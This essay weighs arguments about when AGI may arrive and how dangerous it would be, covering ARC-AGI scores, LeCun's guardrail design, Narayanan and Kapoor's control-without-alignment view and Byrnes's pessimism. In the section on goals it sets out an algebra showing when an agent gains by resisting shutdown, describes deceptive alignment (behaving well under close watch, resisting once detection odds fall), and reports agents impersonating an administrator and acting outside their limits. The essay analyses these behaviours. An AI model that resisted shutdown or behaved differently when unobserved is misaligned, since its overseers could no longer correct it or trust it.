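Chollet wanted to measure how well systems handle unfamiliar cases. In a 2019 paper, he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By this standard, a child who plays decent chess after fifty games is more intelligent than a program that plays better but needed a million games to learn. ARC Prize follows this approach and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a higher standard than matching people at most cognitive work, since a system could do the work well but learn slowly.

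The puzzles in his first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of small colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that every shape falls until it hits something. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorizing solutions to old ones should help little. People find the puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. At least two untrained members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2.

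For years, AI systems did poorly on them. In late 2025, Chollet (2025) still said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, "has plateaued on true generalization". The best of 1,455 teams in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%. When Chollet and his co-authors reviewed the contest in January 2026, they credited much of the recent progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and improves it. This is the error correction that LeCun's formula leaves out. They thought AI reasoning was still limited to areas the model already had knowledge of.

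The 2026 winner scored 91% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Commercial models did better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the November version of Astra, GPT-6.2, at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

By then, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) had introduced a third test, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves, and plan. In the spring, two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

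The table combines ARC Prize's scores with the ones Faisal reported. A "harness" is the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and compresses the history when it gets long.

| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
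| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (spring) | below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap between the columns started an argument about what the test measures. Constantin (2026) takes one side in its headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had taken the other side in July, when its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved a famous mathematical conjecture but did so badly at puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when it was allowed to keep its reasoning and compress its history. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which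 no leading model had got past the first.

OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument. The adapter contains no hints about the games. It lets the model keep its reasoning from the previous move, which the human players could do as well. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because it believes that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. Even with the standard harness, the best score rose from below 1% to 81% in about eight months.

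The efficiency result is harder for a skeptic to explain away, because Chollet's definition is about efficiency. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but its testers found that leading models tend either to fail to learn a game or, once they have learned it, to play about as efficiently as a person. This resembles the all-or-nothing case above, in which a low average error rate doesn't compound.

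That count leaves out two parts of efficiency, money and earlier experience. A full run with the adapter cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000, far more than paying people, who got about $13 from ARC Prize per game attempted. Chollet's definition is supposed to take earlier experience into account, but counting actions shows only how much a player had to learn within the game, not how much training came first, and Astra's training was enormous. The designers tried to make this fair by building the games only from basic notions that everyone has, such as objects and movement. That reduces the problem but can't remove it, particularly once developers know what kind of game to expect.

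Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He hasn't concluded that AGI is here. When ARC Prize launched the third test, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated this in September, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Faisal reports that a fourth test, planned for early 2027, will look at whether AI can come up with new ideas.

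Chollet said beforehand that he would build new tests as AI improved, which is a defense against the charge that he too moved the goalposts. His definition has held up. His forecast that existing methods had reached a plateau has held up less well, unless reasoning models count as a new method. If they do, the new method took only a couple of years to go from first release to passing his tests, so the need for new methods gives little reason to expect a long delay.

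### Two routes to low risk

These arguments are about what AI can do. A skeptic needs another step to conclude from them that the risk of catastrophe is low, and there are two quite different ones.

The simpler argument is that no dangerous system will arrive in the period under discussion. This is valid, but the conclusion holds only for that period. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2100, and thinks that in either case it would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe by that date. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AGI is then 2% by 2040 and 16% by 2100. The 2040 estimate is lower only because AGI is less likely to exist by then, which is no reason to think that AGI would be safe.

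Skeptics of deep learning expect AGI to take longer because they think it needs an idea nobody has had yet. That is also a reason to expect the extra time to help less with safety, since much of what researchers learn about today's language models may not apply to a system built on a new idea. The time would be more useful if AGI were going to develop from those models, because researchers could spend it studying systems similar to the dangerous one.

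A model that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations is less capable, but it is also less predictable, and its developers can't test it in every situation beforehand. According to a podcast summary, Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun physical AI revolution*, LeCun himself argues that nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave, because its training covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts it might receive. This unpredictability is mainly a nuisance while the models stay weak. But someone who accepted the argument and then became convinced that language models would reach AGI after all ought to become more worried than before.

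LeCun avoids this because he also expects that whichever architecture succeeds will be controllable. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that the systems he wants to build would be "controllable and safe by design", whereas developers try to make language models safe by training them further on examples of good behavior (fine-tuning). In a discussion covered by The Decoder, he said that machines would one day have a form of morality, which would depend on how people set their goals and guardrails.

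LeCun calls this design objective-driven AI. In rough outline, the system has a world model, which is a trained network that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. An objective measures how far a predicted outcome is from what the user asked for, and guardrails rule some outcomes out. Before acting, the system searches for the plan whose predicted outcome best meets the objective without breaking a guardrail. For example, a warehouse robot asked to fetch a box would discard any route on which it predicts hitting someone, even if that route is the fastest.

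This would have an advantage over fine-tuning, which makes bad outputs less likely but leaves it hard to tell which ones remain. A guardrail applies to every plan the system considers, including plans unlike any in its training, and engineers can read and test the guardrail separately. But the system would be safe only if several conditions hold.

The guardrail checks a *predicted* outcome. If the world model wrongly predicts that the robot will miss the person, the plan passes. The world model is a neural network trained on examples, so Marcus's argument about unfamiliar cases applies to it too. LeCun's own formula also applies. If the model mispredicts 1% of steps and each error spoils the rest of the forecast, it forecasts a 100-step plan correctly all the way through only 37% of the time. LeCun could reply that the system would look at the world after every step and plan again. That is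 a good reply, but defenders of language models make the same one to him.

Someone also has to write the guardrails. "Don't hit anyone" is fairly easy to express in terms of positions and speeds, but "don't manipulate people" and "don't gain more power than the task needs" are much harder to specify, and these are the guardrails that matter for preventing catastrophe. A planner that searches well will find the gaps in its rules. Strengthening the search makes the system more useful but also better at finding those gaps, so the guardrails would have to improve along with it.

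A perfectly controllable system could still be dangerous, because it does what its controller wants. A company in a hurry could loosen the safety rules, and a government or a criminal could write different ones.

Investors have given LeCun a billion dollars, which shows they think his approach might work. But nobody can test whether its safety properties hold in a system with broad abilities until someone builds one. His case for safety also depends on his architecture reaching those abilities first. If language models with good memory and tools become dangerous before world models do, the systems that exist will be the kind he calls uncontrollable, and his claims about the safety of his own design won't apply to them.

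## The argument that AI is a tool and that intelligence is not power

LeCun expects AI to be controllable because of a design that nobody has yet scaled up. Narayanan and Kapoor, without relying on any particular design, think people can keep control of AI because it is a tool. But "tool" can mean three different things here, and writers often confuse them.

Someone who calls AI a tool may mean that it has no goals of its own, or that people choose whether to give it autonomy and so can withhold it. They may also mean that intelligence gives little power without resources, access and institutional standing (the recognized right to do things such as sign a contract or prescribe a drug). Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a system with no goals of its own could do great damage if someone gave it a bad goal and let it act without restriction, and keeping a system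 disconnected from everything might make it harmless even if its goals were alarming.

### Goals that people supply

People who claim that AI has no goals often do so by objecting to how others describe it. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to a viral description of OpenAI's agents as a series of secret "civilizations", and recommended a response by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth. The dispute was over vocabulary rather than behavior, since Seth also wrote that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", and Moody found it worrying that some had impersonated a human administrator.

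They may be right about the vocabulary, but the argument for danger assumes only that a system chooses actions by how likely they are to bring about some result, whether or not it wants things as people do. A chess program has no feelings about winning, yet it protects its queen, because a side without a queen usually loses. Developers build agents to pursue results over much longer tasks, and users supply the goals.

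In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with nearly everything. Researchers call them instrumental goals. In the best-known illustration, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources, including the ones people need to survive, to make more.

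Some simple algebra shows why the content of the goal hardly matters. Suppose an agent will finish its task with probability *q* if nobody interrupts it, and its operators will shut it down first with probability *p*. If it leaves the off switch alone, its chance of finishing is (1 − *p*)*q*. Now suppose it could try to prevent the shutdown, and that its operators would catch it and stop it for good with probability *d*. Its chance of finishing would then be (1 − *d*)*q*. So resisting makes success more likely whenever

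*d* < *p*.

The *q* cancels, so the condition is the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips. If the operators have a 10% chance of stopping the agent if it doesn't resist, resisting improves its odds when they have a 2% chance of catching it, but not when they have a 30% chance.

The condition assumes that finishing the task is all that counts. Designers could add a penalty for resisting, but, as with LeCun's guardrails, someone would have to specify what counts as resisting. The condition also describes what an agent has reason to do, and a trained network may not plan that consistently. Still, analysts treat the problem as more than hypothetical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists circumventing shutdown to continue a task among the behaviors relevant to loss of control.

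In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the paperclip story rests on dubious assumptions about how people deploy technology. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less important decisions before anyone trusted it with consequential ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would then switch it off and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a system to maximize a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing such behavior, as when a boat-racing program learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. But they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

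This is a good answer to the worry about an AI that takes instructions too literally, since its failures would be early and obvious, but a weaker one to the worry about an agent that resists only when *d* is less than *p*. Operators watch closely during tests, so *d* is high and the agent behaves well. It passes, people give it more responsibility, and it resists only if *d* later falls below *p*. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI helps people detect deception as well as making it possible. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this may not be a solvable engineering problem. In effect, the two sides disagree about whether *d* will stay high as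 AI becomes more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" risk they discuss, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. In their reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander and his colleagues answer that unknown facts, such as what China's leader plans to do about Taiwan, could settle the nuclear question too. They add that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for one before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Even if the distinction holds, calling misalignment speculative gives no reason to think the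 risk is small rather than large, since further research could show it to be either.

### Control without alignment

Most researchers who worry about superintelligence want to align it, but Narayanan and Kapoor want control that works even where alignment fails. They describe a chain in which growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. On the superintelligence view, people probably can't stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they must make sure powerful systems won't act against them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power.

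They don't rely on alignment partly because a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. If someone asks for a persuasive email, the model has no way to tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Access to the user's personal information could help, but it would create new security risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor controlling AI systems through audits, monitoring, automatic stops and limits on what a system can reach, many of which engineers already use for other software and machinery. They don't want a person to have to approve every action, because they expect that the person would end up approving everything without looking, or that a competitor with fewer checks would win. They predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, much as factory workers went from manual labor to running machines.

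People can withhold autonomy from AI but may choose not to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main restraint, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They point to self-driving cars. Waymo has been cautious and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after losing its license. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

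Other harms, however, are harder to trace to the company responsible than crashes are. Narayanan and Kapoor say that with social media, market forces arguably failed and regulators were slow to act, partly because researchers still can't agree on how much harm the products do. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission because Alexander and his colleagues count armed forces among the adopters who matter most. As *AI is not normal technology* points out, the US military already uses AI widely, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of its best model for all lawful purposes.

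The temptation to skip human review should also grow as AI improves. Suppose an AI system takes 40 hours to do a job and a person takes four hours to review it. Skipping the review saves 9% of the total time. If a later system does the same job in one hour and the review still takes four, skipping it saves 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that letting AI do larger tasks from end to end will be an "ever-present temptation". They think the safety risks will naturally limit this, which seems plausible where mistakes are frequent and costly to the company that makes them. It is less plausible where mistakes are rare but very serious, because a company could skip reviews for years before anything went wrong.

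Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves become somewhat less confident. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment didn't even seem particularly hard. A year later, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had acted outside their limits, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026) that control is not a solved problem, and called for research into better methods. They admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. This last concession is important because their safety argument had assumed that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI.

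They still think that control can keep pace with capabilities, given enough investment and the right policies, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment research. Because their optimism depends on these conditions, someone who accepts their view of what control can achieve, but doubts that companies will pay for it, could reasonably be much more worried than they are.

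Alexander and his colleagues agree that control is useful, but mainly early on, while AI is close to human level. They compare it to ordinary computer security, which works because you know you can trust some parts of the system and because few attackers have the resources of a state. An intelligence agency can't assume either. However good its computer security is, it also has to worry about whether its own employees are spies, which is a question of alignment. By this analogy, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is enough as long as AI never becomes that kind of adversary. Whether it could become one depends on how far AI can surpass the people controlling it.

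### Human ability and its limits

The claim that AI can't surpass people by much depends on an account of human ability. The Ezra Klein Show took the title of its October 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, from the slogan for that account.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but tools and accumulated knowledge let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. AI is one more tool, so better AI makes people more capable too.

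They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and they don't think AI is more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. Chess is an exception, which they attribute to speed. When a real task needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the whole. In many other tasks, they think chance limits how well anyone can do and trained people are already close to that limit. They named forecasting and persuasion as tests of this claim.

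Alexander and his colleagues see no reason to put the limit of forecasting ability at the human level. Humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so evolution is unlikely to have given them the highest possible ability. The best performer in a city of a million people will usually beat the best in a village of a hundred, and better tools and methods keep raising the record. They compare treating the current record as the maximum to concluding that the speed of light must be 25 miles per hour because the fastest human runs at that speed.

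In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this objection assumes the biological view of human ability that they reject. They ask if Alexander thinks they would expect a savanna-dweller brought to the present to predict elections. In their view, ability depends on training, data and tools. Better polling makes elections easier to forecast, so even the limit set by chance can move, and advances in AI could improve people's forecasts as well as AI's. They claim only that in forecasting, unlike in chess, huge amounts of computation don't give AI a decisive advantage over trained teams with fairly simple tools.

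This answers the point about evolution, but *AI is not normal technology* makes a better objection. It argues that people using AI do at least as well as AI alone almost by construction, because every improvement in the AI also helps the people using it. Suppose an AI alone solves 70% of a set of problems, and a person working with it solves 80%. Later, the AI solves 95% with or without the person. The AI is no better than the team at either time, but by the second the person contributes nothing.

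After Garry Kasparov lost at chess to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted human-computer teams, arguing that they could beat the strongest computers. By around 2013, according to the critique, the human had become useless. Speed may explain computers' success at chess, but it less obviously explains AI's success at predicting protein structures or finding proofs for mathematical problems that people had worked on for years. The critique says accuracy in predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

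Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is much easier to control if it isn't meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. But a chess player who makes every move the computer recommends is as strong as the computer and has no control over the game. To stay in control, people must be able to check the AI's advice themselves or have another AI they trust check it. They would then need to know whether the second AI is aligned, though that may be an easier problem, since the checker could be simpler and have a narrower job.

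If people are powerful because of their tools and knowledge rather than their biology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, an AI system with the same tools and knowledge could be powerful too. According to the LessWrong critique, the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, and AI systems should be able to hire both people and other AI systems. The critique's conclusion is that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and reply that someone would still have to give the AI systems the money and accounts they need to hire anyone. That may well be right, but then the protection comes from people withholding access, and the distinction between intelligence and power offers little further protection once they grant it.

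### What the tool argument implies about timing

None of this gives much reason to expect AGI to arrive late. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. An AI system that has no goals of its own, acts only with permission and owns nothing could still match people at most cognitive work, possibly as soon as next year.

The argument changes when someone should expect AGI only if their definition of AGI includes power or a comparison with people who use AI. Some people define AGI as a system that can do every economically valuable task. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automating a task tends to make it cheap, so people move on to tasks that AI can't yet do, and the definition keeps getting harder to meet. If the definition required AI to outperform people who have the same AI to help them, AGI might never arrive. A forecaster who answered "never"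 for this reason could agree completely with one who answered "2028" about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

The impact date is different, because transforming an economy takes resources and permission as well as intelligence. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* used this point to dispute the idea that the race is over once a model can write the code for its successor, arguing that having the best model on a laboratory's server isn't enough.

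This argument overlaps with the slow-adoption argument but isn't the same. A hospital might quickly adopt AI for every diagnosis yet still require a doctor to sign each prescription. Adoption would be complete, but the AI would have no authority of its own, and patients would still wait for the doctor. If the hospital later let the AI prescribe on its own, that decision would both speed up treatment and remove a human check.

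Withholding autonomy from AI can therefore both delay its impact and reduce its danger, which fits the human bottleneck that Narayanan described in September 2026. But the delay lasts only as long as people keep the checks in place, and it is not evidence of when AI will be capable enough to work without them. Someone persuaded only by the tool argument could expect AGI within a year or two and still not be very worried.

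## Which argument lowers which estimate

Neither the tool argument nor the case against deep learning is enough on its own to justify both expecting AGI late and thinking it safe. Slow adoption comes closest to supporting both, but it delays AI's impact rather than the arrival of AGI. The table lists how accepting each argument alone should change a person's estimates.

| Argument | Capability date | Impact date | Conditional risk |
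|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Little change | Much later | Lower for accidents in ordinary use, but no lower for attacks |
| Limits of deep learning | Later, by however long the missing idea takes | Later, for effects that need AGI | Could go either way |
| AI as a tool | No change | Later, while people keep human checks | Lower, while control works |

Slow adoption hardly affects when AI becomes capable, because a company can build a system long before any hospital buys it. The exception is abilities that AI can learn only by trying things in the world, such as driving. Narayanan seems to expect very capable systems before long. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he imagines chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI advisers. The poster objects that "normal" is an odd word for such a system,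 since it would have to think much as people do.

Slow adoption affects the estimated impact date most, although critics of the argument think the delay could be short. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander points out that a company adopting computers had to hire an IT department and security experts. AGI could do that work and train the staff too, so a company could sign a contract today and have the AI start integrating itself tomorrow. But Alexander also calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer delay.

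Slow adoption has a mixed effect on conditional risk. It gives institutions time to notice problems when harm comes through ordinary use, but no time against an attacker, who, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, doesn't have to wait for any organization to change.

Doubts about deep learning push back the capability date, but skeptics rarely say by how much. Alexander tries to put a number on it in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a method has gone *t* years without a successor, the rule gives the chance that it will go at least *x* more as

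*t* ÷ (*t* + *x*).

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If AGI needs an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the rule gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously the possibility of AGI around 2030.

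The same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years. And the next big advance may not be the one that AGI needs, or AGI may need several. Alexander expects progress to be faster than the formula implies, because the number of researchers keeps growing. He also thinks a new method would have its full effect sooner than the transformer did, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies already have the computing power.

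If AGI arrives later, any economic effects that need it will also arrive later, though existing models might still transform some industries. The effect on conditional risk depends on what the missing idea turns out to be.

The tool argument mainly lowers conditional risk, because it is a direct reason to think people could control a very capable system. Anyone who thinks AGI might come soon but isn't worried therefore has to rely heavily on this argument or a similar one.

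### A hundredfold disagreement

The numbers in this example are invented. Person A gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and puts the conditional risk at 1%. Person B gives AGI an 80% chance and puts the conditional risk at 25%. The middle rows show what happens if A adopts only one of B's estimates.

| | AGI by 2050 | Conditional risk | Catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
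| A with B's timeline | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| A with B's conditional risk | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Person B | 80% | 25% | 20% |

A and B are 19.8 percentage points apart. If A adopts only B's timeline, the gap shrinks by 0.6 points, and if A adopts only B's conditional risk, it shrinks by 4.8. The remaining 14.4 points close only if A adopts both, because the two estimates are multiplied.

Suppose B tries to alarm A by showing how quickly AI is improving. A might accept all the evidence and become certain that AGI will arrive by 2050, yet still put the chance of catastrophe at only 1%. A still disagrees with B about how dangerous AGI would be, which B may mistake for ignoring the evidence. Evidence that people would struggle to control AGI would raise A's estimate much more. Once A accepted a 25% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2050, B's evidence about the timeline would add 15 percentage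 points to A's estimate instead of 0.6.

If B adopted A's timeline, however, B's estimate would fall from 20% to 5%. So news that AI progress has stalled should reassure B a great deal, while news of a breakthrough hardly worries A. People already worried about AGI therefore have much more reason than people like A to follow every new model closely.

This example treats the date and the danger as independent, which many people would dispute. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, writes that "short timelines are riskier". Suppose A agrees that an earlier arrival would leave too little time to prepare, and raises the conditional risk from 1% to 3% when adopting B's timeline. A's overall estimate then becomes 2.4%, which is 12 times A's original estimate but still far below B's.

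### Accepting the economics and rejecting the safety

Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, which fits the table. The economic argument is mostly about slow adoption, and the safety argument is mostly about keeping AI a tool.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called their original essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI. He thought US growth and employment figures so far fit the idea that AI is a normal technology. He also agreed that bubbles, lost jobs and an early period of "safety chaos" are normal when a powerful technology arrives.

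He disagrees with them about risk. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks later, Kapoor and Narayanan say that he points to cyberattacks and biological threats, and expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new areas. He thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this could justify extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

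Thompson isn't contradicting himself, since the risk of misuse doesn't depend on how fast organizations adopt AI. In arguing against restricting models, Kapoor and Narayanan even assume that the ability to build them spreads quickly. They say hostile states can match the leading models within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, so restrictions would cause little delay. Someone can believe this and still expect insurance companies to take decades to reorganize.

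Part of the dispute is about remedies. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI poses misuse risks, but they object to measures that restrict companies before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people who didn't cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. Cyberattacks and biological weapons don't require AGI, so the example of A and B leaves some of them out, because it counts only catastrophes after AGI arrives.

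Thompson's agreement on the economics is provisional too. He asks what would follow if the essay were wrong, and cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. If believers in superintelligence are right, Thompson writes, AI could strain the economy as well as the law. For now he can accept the essay's view of the economy and still worry about safety, but a single development might overturn his economic view and confirm his fears about safety. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar concession for 2035, granting that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable then.

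In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who tries to find a middle ground between their view and the 2027 scenario may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. That can be true even if they have two separate arguments, provided that both depend on the same premises, chiefly the one about superintelligence.

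A third invented person, C, is 95% confident in the normal-technology view but gives a 5% chance that it is wrong as a whole and the superintelligence view is right. C accepts A's estimates in the first case and B's in the second. Averaging over the two gives C a 23% chance of AGI by 2050, a conditional risk of about 5%, and an overall risk of 1.2%. Most of that overall risk comes from the 5% chance that the superintelligence view is right.

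Now C sees a burst of progress that is four times as likely if the superintelligence view is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, C's confidence in that view rises from 5% to about 17%. The chance of AGI by 2050 rises from 23% to 30%, the conditional risk from 5% to 12%, and the overall risk from 1.2% to 3.6%. C has learned only about the speed of progress, but now thinks AGI would be more than twice as dangerous. A treats the two questions separately, so after seeing the same progress, A would leave the conditional risk at 1%.

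Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the factor of four. They already expect capabilities to advance rapidly, so they don't think a breakthrough favors the rival view. They think it would take other evidence to shift C, such as organizations changing faster than their theory of diffusion allows.

### Late and dangerous

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks language models will never become superintelligent but that AI will probably kill everyone. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* in August 2025, he answered "90% or something" and said he had more or less made up the number. He said it covered AI in his lifetime, rather than language models next year. Since the overall risk can't exceed the risk if AGI is built, his answer implies that AGI would be at least 90% likely to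 end in disaster.

Byrnes's reasons come from the same belief that leads him to dismiss language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain has and language models lack. Humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets using the same basic brain design. He expects researchers to find a comparable algorithm, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he isn't confident about the date.

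He thinks people could train the resulting "brain-like AGI" on something like a single gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one, and governments couldn't keep control by watching a few giant data centers. He also expects it to take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from a system that looks only slightly impressive to superintelligence, while he estimates that the 2027 scenario assumes millions. If he is right, institutions would have no period of gradual deployment in which to learn from small failures, and slow adoption would provide no protection.

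Byrnes also expects such a system to be harder to align. He told Shapira that when developers push a language model too hard toward high ratings from people, it tends to do something stupid, such as repeating one word. A system better at planning would find clever ways to get the same reward, and might treat being switched off as an obstacle. Like LeCun, he prefers goals that engineers can write and read as code to goals learned from thousands of examples. But he thinks almost any goal they would write today would be terribly dangerous, and says he has no workable alternative yet.

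LeCun and Byrnes agree that language models are the wrong route and that a successor would plan using a model of the world. LeCun thinks this design would make AI controllable. Byrnes thinks it would make AI deadly, and he complains that people developing alternatives to language models use words like "controllability" to make the work sound safe. Someone persuaded by LeCun that language models are a dead end would still have to decide who is right about the successor's safety before knowing whether to worry less.

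Many readers of Byrnes's post *Foom & Doom 1* found parts of it hard to accept, and he declines to argue there for some of its main premises, including the claim that language models won't scale to superintelligence. One reader commented that if language models really are limited, this is "a big sigh of relief", because neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Another replied that researchers can now afford many more experiments. A training run using roughly a human brain's lifetime of computation cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected that to fall to about $30,000 in five years. But the commenter still thought such reasons alone justified at most about a 25% chance within ten years.

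Byrnes argues in the post that a simple idea can take a long time to find, as many elegant mathematical proofs did. He expects language models to help researchers look for the algorithm only in the way Google and programming libraries already do. If the models contribute more than that, researchers may find the missing idea sooner.

Others besides Byrnes combine these views. In the LessWrong post *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis doubts that language models will lead to AGI but predicts that, by default, everyone will die within a year of its arrival. One commenter thought that prediction was extremely overconfident after so many cautious ones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, took a milder version of this position in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, before chatbots became popular. He listed conceptual breakthroughs that AI still needed and warned that machines given fixed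 objectives could escape human control.

Marcus doubts that even a hostile superintelligence could kill every human. Of his reasons for thinking that AI won't kill everyone by 2030, this is the only one that would still apply after AGI arrived. It does little to lower the estimated risk of other permanent disasters, such as an AI system taking control but leaving people alive. Someone who shared his technical views could therefore put the risk by 2100 much higher than the risk by 2030.

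### Soon and safe, and late for other reasons

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that AI will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and City Journal's *Something Like Fire* puts him at the optimistic end of the debate about whether AI will do more good than harm. So people can expect AGI soon and look forward to it. But an optimist in this sense can still think the conditional risk is substantial. Someone who thinks AGI has a 90% chance of bringing a golden age and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might reasonably call themselves an optimist, although their estimate of the conditional risk is ten times A's.

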